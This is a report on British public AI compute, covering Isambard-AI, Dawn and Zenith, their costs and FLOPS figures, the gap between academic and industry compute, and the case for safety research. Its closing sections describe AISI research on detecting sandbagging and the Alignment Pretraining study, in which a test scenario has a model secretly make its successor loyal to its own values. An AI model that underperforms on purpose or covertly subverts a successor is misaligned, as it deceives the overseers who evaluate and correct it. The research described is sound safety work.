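# Public computing power for AI research and safety in the United Kingdom

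## Public computing power for AI, and the machines Britain has

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, together with the chips that supply it. Public compute is compute that a government pays for and allocates by application, usually free of charge. In the United Kingdom, most public compute for AI comes from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a programme of supercomputers that began in 2023. Its users include university researchers, small companies and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The first two machines were Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. A newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, opened to its first users in August 2026. The government has promised to increase the programme's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

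The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the programme, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) took it over in 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, distributes much of the money and handles applications. The idea came from an independent review of British computing, which called for at least 3,000 AI chips in March 2023. According to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), a paper on the design of the Bristol machine, the country's largest earlier systems had a few hundred chips each, all of an older generation.

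### What the chips do, and why they have to be connected

Engineers first designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw images on screens. Drawing an image means doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of points at once, so a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. An ordinary processor (a CPU) has at most a few hundred, each more versatile. Neural networks require much the same kind of arithmetic. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying large tables of them by the numbers that represent a text. Modern AI chips have special circuits for this multiplication. NVIDIA, the dominant maker, calls its circuits Tensor Cores.

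A single chip has too little memory to train a large model, and would take too long. Training a model with 70 billion parameters, a medium size by current standards, takes about 1,120 gigabytes of memory. Each parameter needs roughly 16 bytes, because the software has to store the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and a running record of earlier corrections. Each GPU in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs twelve of them just to fit.

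Time is the harder limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. Training this model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each of Bristol's chips sustained 40 per cent of its listed speed for 16-bit arithmetic, one chip would need about 500 years, and all 5,448 together would need just under five weeks.

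But dividing the work like this only helps if the chips stay synchronised. In the usual method, groups of chips work through different batches of text, and each group calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch, and they repeat this hundreds of thousands of times or more. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 140 gigabytes. Isambard-AI has a 200-gigabit-per-second network card for every GPU, which can send one set in about six seconds. A one-gigabit office connection would take nearly 19 minutes. Real software shortens the waits by splitting up the exchange and overlapping it with calculation, but the office connection is still 200 times slower, which is why 5,000 GPUs scattered among university departments are no substitute for 5,000 in one room.

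### Training, inference and the cloud

Training builds a model from data. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and it places quite different demands on a machine. A single request needs only enough chips to hold the model in memory, and requests are independent of each other, so a company can spread them over many sites. But inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and users expect quick answers. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned for four kinds of work: experiments (short, interactive, sometimes large), training runs that occupy much of the machine for days or months, fine-tuning (adapting a finished model with a little more training, usually on few chips) and inference. Much AI research doesn't involve training a large model. Studying how an existing model behaves under pressure, for example, requires inference and perhaps a handful of GPUs.

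Commercial cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out the same sorts of chip by the hour. Their customers draw on a shared pool and normally get small numbers of chips at once. A traditional supercomputer is one machine in one place, with a network fast enough for a single job to run across all of it. Users log in through a text terminal and queue their jobs, and a scheduler starts each job when enough chips are free.

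The Bristol team tried to make their machine work more like a cloud service. Many AI researchers had trained on cloud services and had never used a job queue, so McIntosh-Smith and colleagues gave them a web portal and notebooks that run code in the browser, alongside the older methods. They also argued, in defence of their own design, that tightly connected chips in a single data centre can be hard to find in public clouds. The largest AI companies do train their models in commercial data centres, on clusters with very fast networks, but a university group may not be able to rent such a cluster at short notice. Whatever the hardware, public machines differ from commercial clouds in their terms of supply. Academic users do not pay, officials decide who gets access, and capacity is fixed until somebody builds more.

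### Isambard-AI

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Isambard-AI from 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 "superchips". Each combines a 72-core CPU with one H100-type GPU, so the machine provides roughly 5,448 H100-equivalents, a unit analysts often use to compare AI data centres. The machine has 1,362 nodes, each containing four superchips that share around 864 gigabytes of memory.

The available electricity determined the size of the University of Bristol's supercomputer. The university first proposed 3,000 GPUs, in July 2023. The government asked for a machine as large as the site could power, which meant five megawatts, and HPE and NVIDIA found that 5,448 chips would fit under that limit. That allows about 918 watts per chip, including cooling, storage and networking. Space was also limited, to about 550 square metres of car park at the National Composites Centre, a manufacturing research centre on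 the edge of the city. The university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* describes something like four large shipping containers joined together. Liquid running through pipes in the hardware carries off the heat. Cooling adds only about 6 per cent to the computer's own electricity use, whereas in older air-cooled machines it could double it. The university says the project went from concept to operation in under two years, with users on the full system from August 2025.

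The money came from the Treasury and reached Bristol as a UKRI grant. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, which describes the grant, says it covers hardware, software, site works, power, security and staff, and five years of operation after acceptance, with an option for a sixth. The university bought the machine, maintains it and manages access through its Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. It is less clear who legally owns the hardware, because the published extract from the grant terms, the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, makes the university accountable for the project but has no clause on ownership. For most purposes, ownership matters less than the grant's conditions, which include UKRI's right to audit the spending and the right of either the university or the funder to approve users.

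The same terms ruled out commercial use and listed AI safety research first among the machine's purposes. Policy has since changed, and Bristol now also provides dedicated access for companies in the portfolio of Sovereign AI, the government unit and fund that invests in British AI firms.

### What Isambard-AI cost

Three prices for the machine are in circulation, and they appear to differ because they cover different things. The best known is £225 million, the government award announced in HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023). McIntosh-Smith and colleagues gave "over £200M", which covers only the hardware, the container-style data centre, and the plant for power and cooling. The difference of up to £25 million presumably paid for work such as site preparation and installation, though no published breakdown confirms this. Their other figure,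 over £300 million, adds the running costs for an expected life of five to six years. Most of the running costs are for electricity, and much of the rest is for the support team.

TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*, a trade-press report from the official launch, gives the same split of £225 million to build the machine and £75 million to run it for five years. The cost of another construction project should therefore be compared with the £225 million, and the cost of renting for five years with the total of about £300 million.

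The 2023 announcement also contained a figure of £300 million, but that sum covered the whole AIRR package, including Dawn, so it cannot be the same as the lifetime cost of the Bristol machine alone. A later official total is large enough to cover both machines. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government guidance page of June 2026, put the investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at over £350 million by 2030. By October, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* gave the same sum for Isambard-AI and Zenith. Because the total stayed the same when one of the two machines changed, it is best read as a round number for the programme, and subtracting the Bristol machine's cost from it would not give a reliable price for a Cambridge machine.

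### The machines at Cambridge and Edinburgh

Dawn is much smaller than Isambard-AI and uses chips from a rival supplier, Intel. It has 1,024 GPUs in 256 Dell servers, which Intel and Dell put together with the British firm StackHPC, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn*. It was installed in 2023, before Isambard-AI, and the University of Cambridge runs it. The university's *Under the bonnet at Dawn, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) lists UKRI and the UK Atomic Energy Authority as design partners alongside Intel and Dell. Its public funding came through the AIRR package.

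Zenith is the expansion of Dawn under a new name, with chips from a third manufacturer, AMD. The government put £36 million into it, £16 million from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI, according to *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* in the student newspaper Varsity. Dell supplied the servers, each with eight GPUs. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* credits two UKRI grants, one under the AIRR and one under the National Compute Resource, a separate programme for scientific computing. In October 2026 UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on the AIRR's entry-level access route.

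ARCHER2, at the University of Edinburgh, is the kind of national supercomputer Britain built for simulation before the focus shifted to AI. Its main system has no GPUs. The ARCHER2 specification lists 5,860 nodes with 750,080 CPU cores, which scientists have used to simulate the climate, materials and the flow of air through jet engines. Two of UKRI's research councils, for engineering and for the natural environment, paid £79 million for it, and EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, hosts it. Its operators scheduled user access to end on 20 November 2026. EPCC (2026) expects the successor to enter service in the first quarter of 2028, so British researchers will have to run their simulations on other machines for more than a year.

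### AI exaFLOPS

In its announcement, HPE gave the speed of Isambard-AI as 200 quadrillion calculations per second in one place and over 21 quintillion in another. Both figures are correct, but they differ about a hundredfold because they count different kinds of calculation. The government has set its target using the kind that gives the larger figure, so the difference matters when interpreting that target.

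Computers store a number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Simulations generally need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors compound over millions of steps. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, which a chip can multiply much faster. One AI exaFLOPS is a billion billion of these low-precision operations per second, at the chip's theoretical peak.

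For the GH200, NVIDIA lists an 8-bit peak of 3,958 teraFLOPS, or trillion operations per second. The sum for the whole machine is then

5,448 × 3,958 trillion ≈ 21.6 billion billion operations per second,

or 21.6 AI exaFLOPS, which is the source of the "over 21" in official descriptions.

However, a footnote in NVIDIA's table qualifies the 3,958 figure as "With sparsity". If two in every four neighbouring parameters are zero, the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Few training runs meet this condition, and without it the peak, called the dense peak, is half as high, at 1,979 teraFLOPS. Many training runs also do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, for which the dense peak halves again, to 990 teraFLOPS.

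| Kind of arithmetic | One GH200, teraFLOPS | Isambard-AI, exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity (the government's unit) | 3,958 | 21.6 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 10.8 |
| 16-bit, dense | 990 | 5.4 |
| 64-bit, as measured on the whole machine | – | 0.22 |

The last row comes from TOP500, which ranks scientific supercomputers by how fast they solve an enormous set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Isambard-AI's measured speed on this test was 216.5 petaFLOPS (million billion operations per second), against a theoretical maximum of 278.6. The 21.6 figure is instead the manufacturer's advertised speed per chip multiplied by the number of chips. No real training run comes near it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

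AI exaFLOPS can be used to compare machines if every machine is measured that way, but the choice of unit changes how large the gaps between them appear. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an online map last updated in April 2026, credited Isambard-AI with 21 AI exaFLOPS and Dawn with 1, against a government target of 420 for 2030. Isambard-AI is therefore about 21 times as powerful as Dawn by this measure, but only 11 times as powerful by the 64-bit test, in which TOP500's *Dawn* entry records 19.46 petaFLOPS. The government said that the Zenith upgrade would raise Dawn's power sixfold. In June 2026 TOP500 listed a new Dell machine at Cambridge with the same AMD chips as Zenith. It is almost certainly Zenith, and its score of 34.77 petaFLOPS is less than twice Dawn's. AI developers and climate modellers could reasonably disagree about how much Cambridge gained from the purchase.

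### GPU-hours

Users do not apply for exaFLOPS. They apply for GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being the use of one GPU for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. If Isambard-AI ran without a pause it would supply

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours a year.

Training the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier would use about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or 9 per cent of the machine's year. The full year would cover about ten such training runs, or some 4,770 awards of 10,000 GPU-hours, the most that the entry-level route gives to one project. Whoever allocates the time has to decide how to divide it between large training runs and small projects.

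Isambard-AI could supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, and maintenance, faults and gaps between jobs reduce that. Spreading £300 million over five years of unbroken running gives a cost of at least about £1.26 per GPU-hour, and idle time raises it. The amount of work done in a GPU-hour also varies between machines. Dawn's 1,024 chips could supply 9 million GPU-hours a year, 19 per cent of Isambard-AI's total, but Dawn has only about 5 per cent of Isambard-AI's AI exaFLOPS.

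Many researchers support public spending on computing power because they think science needs machines that the market will not supply. A second group supports it for the sake of AI safety, and a third for national control and economic growth. Critics want the state to spend less, rent computing power or share it with other countries.

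## The case that researchers need machines the market will not supply

### What the Future of Compute Review found

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), which led to the AIRR, is the fullest official statement of the scientists' case. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also a vice president of research at Google, led a panel of five. Three members held university posts, and universities stood to gain from the spending the panel recommended. Still, much of what the panel reported consists of counts rather than judgments.

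In March 2023 researchers in Britain could use fewer than 1,000 NVIDIA A100s, the most common chip in AI research at the time. A machine belonging to DiRAC, a facility for theoretical science, had 456, Cambridge had 320 and a system called Baskerville had 208, for a total of 984. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer had about 14,000 and Perlmutter in the United States had 6,000, though AI researchers shared both with other scientists. Meta used 21,400 in 2022.

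The clearest example of the consequences is a team from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind that used neural networks to approximate the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of chemistry. The team needed 850,000 GPU-hours and got them from JUWELS Booster, a German public machine. The work would have fully occupied all 984 of Britain's A100 chips for 36 days. According to the Review, the team's industrial partners could not open their internal systems to the project, and commercial clouds cost too much and lacked fast enough connections between chips. Isambard-AI could now supply the same number of GPU-hours in six and a half days.

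Researchers at two London universities who were building models of brain scans bought a few dozen chips and relied on free access to Cambridge-1, a supercomputer owned by NVIDIA. The panel thought such access too unpredictable to support public research. Researchers also told the panel that they had lost some of their independence by relying on industrial or foreign partners.

The panel proposed an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-specification chips, to open by summer 2023. It expected this to cover exploratory work by every AI researcher in the country as well as large training runs. It based the figure on existing British supply, other countries' purchases and the size of recent academic projects. French researchers had trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months, and a Chinese team had used 768 for more than two months. The figure was a sensible guess from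 precedent, but the panel had no measurement of how much machine time British researchers would use, and it complained about the lack of data.

### The economic argument

DSIT (2025) added an economic rationale in the evidence annex to its Compute Roadmap, the government's plan for computing. Neither document sets out the argument in order, but their points form a coherent case.

Researchers cannot sell most of the benefits of their work. When a laboratory publishes a method or releases a model, anybody can use it, and the laboratory collects little or nothing in return. A laboratory that bought only as much computing as its own income justified would therefore buy too little. The same reasoning supports public money for microscopes and salaries. For scientific computing, an appraisal cited in the Review forecast benefits of between £3 billion and £9.1 billion from £466 million of public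 spending, including gains to people other than the users. The forecast was made to support an investment, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

Researchers also cannot always make up for a smaller machine by running it for longer. A project that needs 1,000 connected chips for a month may be impossible on 50 because the model will not fit in memory. Yet hardly any research group could keep 1,000 chips busy all year, and the panel judged that a leading machine would cost too much for any single institution, so somebody has to buy the whole machine and share its time among research groups.

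Cloud companies already rent out such machines, so the argument also needs a claim about price. The best figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmarking study of academic computing. It found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. If the machine were in constant use for those five years, owning it would cost $0.57 per GPU-hour and renting $1.86. The ownership figure appears to cover only the hardware, since the study prices a four-GPU machine at $85,000, so electricity and staff would narrow the gap. Of the academics surveyed, 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing.

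DSIT also called cloud costs prohibitive, but gave no cloud price. Its evidence is that one H100 chip can cost up to £36,000, a figure from a single supplier's product page. This is on the high side, since Khandelwal and colleagues priced two H100s at $60,000. At DSIT's figure, bulk purchase looks attractive. Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build, or about £41,300 per chip, including the processors, network, cooling and building, while a researcher who paid £36,000 for a single card would also have to buy a computer to run it.

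The steps in this argument support different policies. If research has benefits that cannot be sold, that justifies a subsidy, which the government could pay as cash for researchers to spend on cloud services. Where a machine is too large for one group to buy alone, there is a case for pooling, which a consortium of universities or a company could organise. The case for the state paying to build a machine depends on the price and quality of the commercial alternative, which change from year to year. The Review noted that cheaper forms of cloud contract were appearing, and suggested renting capacity while the new machines were being built.

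### Is a supercomputer a public good?

DSIT described the problem as the "under-provision of public goods", but GPU time is not a public good in the economic sense. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude people who have not paid. Street lighting comes close. A GPU running one job is unavailable for others, and its operators decide who gets access. A half-empty machine would be slightly closer to a public good, because an extra user would take nothing from the others, but most British systems were full or nearly full when the panel asked.

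Research findings are the public good, and machine time is one of the things needed to produce them, along with data, salaries and laboratory space. A published theorem or a freely available model can serve any number of people, and its creators cannot easily charge them. The argument for subsidy is therefore strong for users who publish and weak for a company that keeps its results to itself. Public facilities often require users to publish, and according to the Review this puts some businesses off. On this economic argument, that is no reason to drop the rule. If the state wants to give free time to firms that keep their results secret, it needs another justification, such as growth or national control.

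DSIT's annex is also somewhat circular. It identifies the market failure as "the under-provision of public compute resources", which is a shortage of the proposed remedy. The panel said instead that cost, risk and rapid technical change hold back private investment. This does not fit its own examples very well, since OpenAI used 10,000 chips in 2020 and Meta used more than twice as many in 2022. Private investors were funding AI computing on a huge scale, but for customers who could pay, and most academics could not.

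### RETFound and the shrunken scans

DSIT's main example of research held back by a lack of computing is RETFound, a model for detecting disease from images of the retina. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, published in Nature. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, which other people then adapt to particular tasks. The team, from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, trained theirs on 1.6 million images by hiding about three-quarters of each one and making the model fill in the rest, which requires no diagnoses from doctors. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Moorfields launch AI model to boost global research into reducing blindness*, the adapted model can match other systems with as little as a tenth of the human labelling. RETFound is also a good example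 of research whose benefits were not sold, because the team put the model online free of charge.

DSIT says the researchers had to shrink their scans from 1000 × 1000 pixels to 128 × 128 because computing was limited and they had to store the data securely. They also had to process fewer images at a time, which slowed training. The 128 × 128 figure may be wrong, as *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review of medical AI, gives 224 × 224. Either reduction would have removed most of the detail, leaving 1.6 per cent of the original pixels at 128 × 128 or 5 per cent at 224 × 224. Some signs of diabetic eye disease are tiny, so the loss could plausibly matter.

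RETFound's network cuts each image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and compares the squares with one another. An image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 196 squares, and a full-sized scan would yield about 3,900. The computation grows at least in proportion to the number of squares, so training on full-sized scans would have taken at least twenty times as much. DSIT put the training at 8 to 16 A100s for a month, or between 5,760 and 11,520 GPU-hours, which is roughly one entry-level AIRR award today. The full-sized version would need at least 115,000 to 230,000 GPU-hours. That is far beyond an entry-level award, but the whole Bristol machine could supply it in less than two days.

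A bigger public machine might not have produced a better RETFound. The 224-pixel input is standard for this type of network, and the team might have chosen it anyway. The machine would also have been useful only if its operators could store the patient data securely. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the team's computing came from an NHS-led data hub whose capabilities grew out of a collaboration with DeepMind. The panel thought researchers should not have to rely on this sort of industrial connection, although it worked in this case.

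Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, reported a later rival to RETFound that needed 400 times less compute. Based on DSIT's figures for RETFound, that would mean between 14 and 29 GPU-hours of training, or about a day on a single GPU. Better methods can evidently replace a great deal of hardware, at least once somebody has shown that such a model is possible. But local hardware still affects how hospitals can take part. Under the plan for a worldwide successor, described in Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model*, institutions with GPUs can adapt models on site and keep their patients' data, while those without GPUs can send de-identified data elsewhere.

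### The divide between universities and industry

Researchers have been measuring the difference between academic and industrial computing since at least 2020. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analysed 171,394 conference papers and found that large technology firms and the world's top fifty universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012. They attributed the widening gap between the firms and other universities to a "compute divide".

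*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap between academia and industry using 650 notable AI models. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute relative to others of their time, academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022 teams drawn only from industry were producing around 81 per cent. In a separate analysis of papers from a leading conference in 2021, teams with industrial members reported hardware five times as powerful, on average, as purely academic teams did.

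Academia's share of the largest models has since fallen further. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites figures for 2024 showing that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models, while academia produced none by the count of Epoch AI, a research group. The paper also reports that a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time. That figure appears to come from the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, who questioned 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. So even the latest statement of the problem relies on a small survey that is more than two years old and recruited participants through social media and word of mouth.

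Two-thirds of the 50 respondents rated their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41 per cent, the local cluster could not run a job across more than one server, which one respondent called "a bummer" for models of more than seven billion parameters. But Khandelwal and colleagues showed that academics could do more than they assumed. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. With better software settings, four A100s could do the same job in 18 days, using less than half the total GPU time. A model of 6.9 billion parameters would still take the same four chips 170 days, which is impractical for a doctoral student.

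A larger study gives a less gloomy picture. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined thousands of papers on foundation models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. Academics led 4,851 of the papers and industry led 1,425. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Only the studies that trained models from scratch used significantly more than others, and they made up 13 per cent of the total. Evidently a researcher can publish at the best conferences without a supercomputer. (On whether more compute brings more citations, they found a modest association with the number of GPUs and a stronger one with total processing power, while *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) states its own answer in its title.)

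Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, and where Hao and colleagues could check with the authors, nearly half had used more than they had reported. Academics also choose projects that fit the machines they have, so if everybody has four GPUs, the typical paper will use four, whether or not its authors would have preferred to do something else. The satisfaction survey is better evidence of frustrated plans, despite its size.

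The gap with industry also does not measure what universities lack. Besiroglu and colleagues listed money, engineering skill and closeness to cloud companies among its causes, but also noted that academic research is more varied and often needs less compute. A university has no obvious reason to train a commercial chatbot. They wanted public machines to be used for work that companies neglect, such as risky new ideas and models for tropical diseases. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in its response to the Review that access to models companies have already built might help academics study them more directly than chips would. It recommended that the AIRR supply both. Remote access is enough for testing how a model answers questions, but a researcher who wants to change its training or examine its internal workings needs a copy of the model and computers to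 run it on.

### Does a queue prove a shortage?

DSIT's main evidence of unmet demand in Britain is that UKRI's AI GPU cluster "was oversubscribed by 350%" in 2024. The annex gives UKRI reporting as the source but does not name the cluster or cite a document. The phrase could mean that applicants requested either 3.5 or 4.5 times the available time. For earlier machines, the Review reported that DiRAC was 120 per cent oversubscribed and that Cambridge had allocated all its time six months ahead.

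We cannot tell from the length of the queue how much capacity would be worth buying. The computing time was free, and people will ask for something free even if it is worth much less to them than it costs to supply. Applicants who expect cuts may also ask for more than they need, or try several facilities at once. But researchers who expect a refusal may never apply, so the queue may also understate demand. *Future of compute review*, evidence to the panel from a group of AI governance specialists, refers to this "substantial latent demand" among academics.

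The country should buy more machine time if the best of the rejected proposals are expected to bring more public benefit than they would cost. Isambard-AI costs at least £1.26 per GPU-hour, so an entry-level award of 10,000 GPU-hours costs the public at least £12,600. Charging researchers the full price would not show whether the benefit exceeds that cost, because their money comes mostly from the same government, and a scientist with no cloud budget cannot show that she values cloud computing by paying for it.

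Researchers' efforts to get round a shortage are more informative than the number of applications they submit. According to the Review, some researchers paid for commercial cloud time when public machines were unavailable. One obtained six times as many GPU-hours from European systems as were available to them in Britain. The chemistry team won time in Germany that the operators could have used for other work. These cases are good evidence that some valuable work did not fit on British machines in 2023, and they justify a first large purchase better than the 350 per cent figure does. However, there are too few of them to show how large the next purchase should be.

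Public facilities could have supplied much of the missing evidence. Reviewers score applications for national machines, and those scores would show whether the rejected applications were nearly as good as the successful ones or much worse. But the panel found that the facilities did not routinely collect data on unsuccessful applications.

This gap matters more now that the government has promised a twentyfold expansion. techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) complained that plans to enlarge the AIRR did not seem to rest on a deeper understanding of the country's needs. (techUK is a trade association, and one of its directors had sat on Ghahramani's panel.) Two months later DSIT supported the target with a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that the public sector could need an extra 420 exaFLOPS by 2030. This was separate from DSIT's forecast of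 a national shortfall in gigawatts. McKinsey named public services, healthcare and defence, but not university research, and most of the projected growth came from running AI models in healthcare.

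## The case for public computing in AI safety, and the research done so far

Private companies own most of the machines that can train a large AI model, so they decide most of what gets studied on them. A company has good reason to investigate faults that would put off its customers, but less reason to use machine time to show that a safeguard it relies on doesn't work, or to publish the result. Supporters of public compute for AI safety therefore argue that the state and independent researchers need computers of their own.

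### The argument from interests

Five specialists made this argument in *Future of compute review*, their evidence to Ghahramani's panel. They were Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin and Katherine Collins of the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark and Jared Mueller of the AI company Anthropic. They argued that whichever groups have large-scale compute will determine the interests and incentives that shape AI. They asked for more capacity for academics, especially those working on safety, security and beneficial uses. They expected this to improve outside scrutiny of commercial research and shift incentives towards longer-term benefits. In a separate submission, the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also asked for support for academic research and for outside scrutiny of the models that use the most compute.

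Companies publish a good deal of safety research, and Anthropic staff co-wrote one of the best-known studies that credit Isambard-AI, so "determine" is too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the owners of the machines choose among many possible questions, and that outsiders would choose some different ones. That is enough to support the case for public computing, provided outsiders use public machines for work that companies would have neglected.

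The five specialists also wanted the government to monitor who uses large amounts of compute. They argued that chips are easier to monitor than data, algorithms or talent, because officials can count them and a few firms dominate supply. They proposed tiers of oversight based on how much compute a developer used. Such oversight needs no public supercomputer and would presumably cost much less than one. The panel did not take up the proposal. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) welcomed the proposed AIRR but called the Review a missed opportunity to lead in governing compute. So public machines are only one way a government worried about AI could use compute policy, and the people who argued for them on safety grounds did not think they were enough.

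### Safety in the grant terms

The panel had recommended the AIRR mainly to support research. By the time the government chose a site, it was preparing to host the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, DSIT held its first call with the University of Bristol on 18 August, and the government announced the award 26 days later, on 13 September, seven weeks before the summit.

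The grant terms reflect the politics of that autumn. The project description, published by the University of Bristol, commits the machine to supporting "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", followed by research by universities, charities and public bodies. The only public body it names is the AI Frontier Taskforce, the government team that became AISI, but it does not reserve any of the machine's time for safety. ITPro's trade-press report *Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful and sustainable supercomputer* quotes Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, who also named AISI among the organisations that would benefit.

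The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute. That figure is the total value of machines in the AIRR and the government's exascale programme, which is for the largest scientific supercomputers, and AISI shares these machines with thousands of other people. AISI's own funding is £66 million a year. Isambard-AI costs about £60 million a year when its £300 million cost is spread over five years, so AISI could not have bought a similar machine without giving up nearly everything else it does. Priority access to shared machines costs far less, and it suits an organisation that needs many chips in some weeks and few in others.

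The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out a dedicated track for this priority on the AIRR, alongside the tracks for other users. AISI decides who uses this capacity. The government said the institute would use it to evaluate models, analyse the risks of the most advanced ones, and carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. It did not say how large the track would be, and techUK responded that the new allocation model needed more detail.

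It is also hard to find out how much time AISI has used. According to the abstract of a talk by AISI's Jason Gwartz, listed in the draft programme in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*, the institute has used Isambard-AI since the earliest pilots, for everything from daily coding to large training jobs. But neither the programme, nor AISI's description of its resources, nor the Roadmap gives a number of GPU-hours. One per cent of the machine would be 54 chips, or up to 477,000 GPU-hours a year. An outsider cannot tell from the public documents whether AISI uses less than that or twenty times as much.

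### Which safety research needs a supercomputer

AISI is best known for testing leading companies' models before release, and this work mostly does not need a British supercomputer. The model usually runs on the company's own servers. The testers send it tasks and read its responses, so they need ordinary computers to host the test and either free access to the model or money to pay for using it.

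Testing still uses plenty of compute. AISI found in July 2026 that a larger compute budget changes the capability an evaluation measures. A model that can make more attempts at a task, or reason about it for longer, will often solve more of it, so a low score may only show that the tester stopped early. But the extra compute for testing a company's closed model comes from the company's own chips, so another thousand GPUs in Bristol would not help.

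Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the parameters, so anybody with enough GPUs can examine and retrain a copy. This access matters for some of the harder safety problems. In an abstract for the same Bristol Centre for Supercomputing event, Sid Black of AISI described a game in which one team tried to detect whether models had deliberately underperformed in a test, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The researchers tried ten detection methods and found that current ones may be insufficient. The more effective methods required deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often don't have.

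Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones, at least in one dangerous field. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Researchers who can only study open-weight models are therefore working with models fairly close to the current state of the art.

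Researchers outside AI companies most clearly need a large computer to train models from scratch. To learn how training text affects a model's behaviour, they have to train several models that differ only in that text. They cannot learn this by testing a finished commercial model, because nobody outside the company can change the text it was trained on.

### Alignment Pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this sort in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether language models misbehave partly because they are trained on so much text about AI misbehaving. Novels, news stories and safety research contain many machines that lie to people and seize power. A model that has learned to predict such text might, when told it is an AI assistant, predict that it should act the same way. The researchers called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour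 that departs from what an AI's developers intend. Three of the six researchers worked at Geodesic Research, a small group in Cambridge, and one worked at AISI.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, a stage called pretraining, and then from 50 billion tokens of better and longer text, a stage called midtraining. There were four main versions:

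- One read ordinary text.
- For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories of sinister non-human minds. The filter caught 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, and they filled the space with repeats of the remainder.
- A third read the ordinary text plus invented documents in which an AI faced a serious choice and took the bad option.
- The last read similar documents in which the AI took the good option.

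The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the text in each case. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million of them, as research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and plot summaries.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario the model has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers produced invented documents to match 2,671 of the questions. They held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to find out whether any effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered. These are the shares of questions on which each version chose the misaligned action:

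| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

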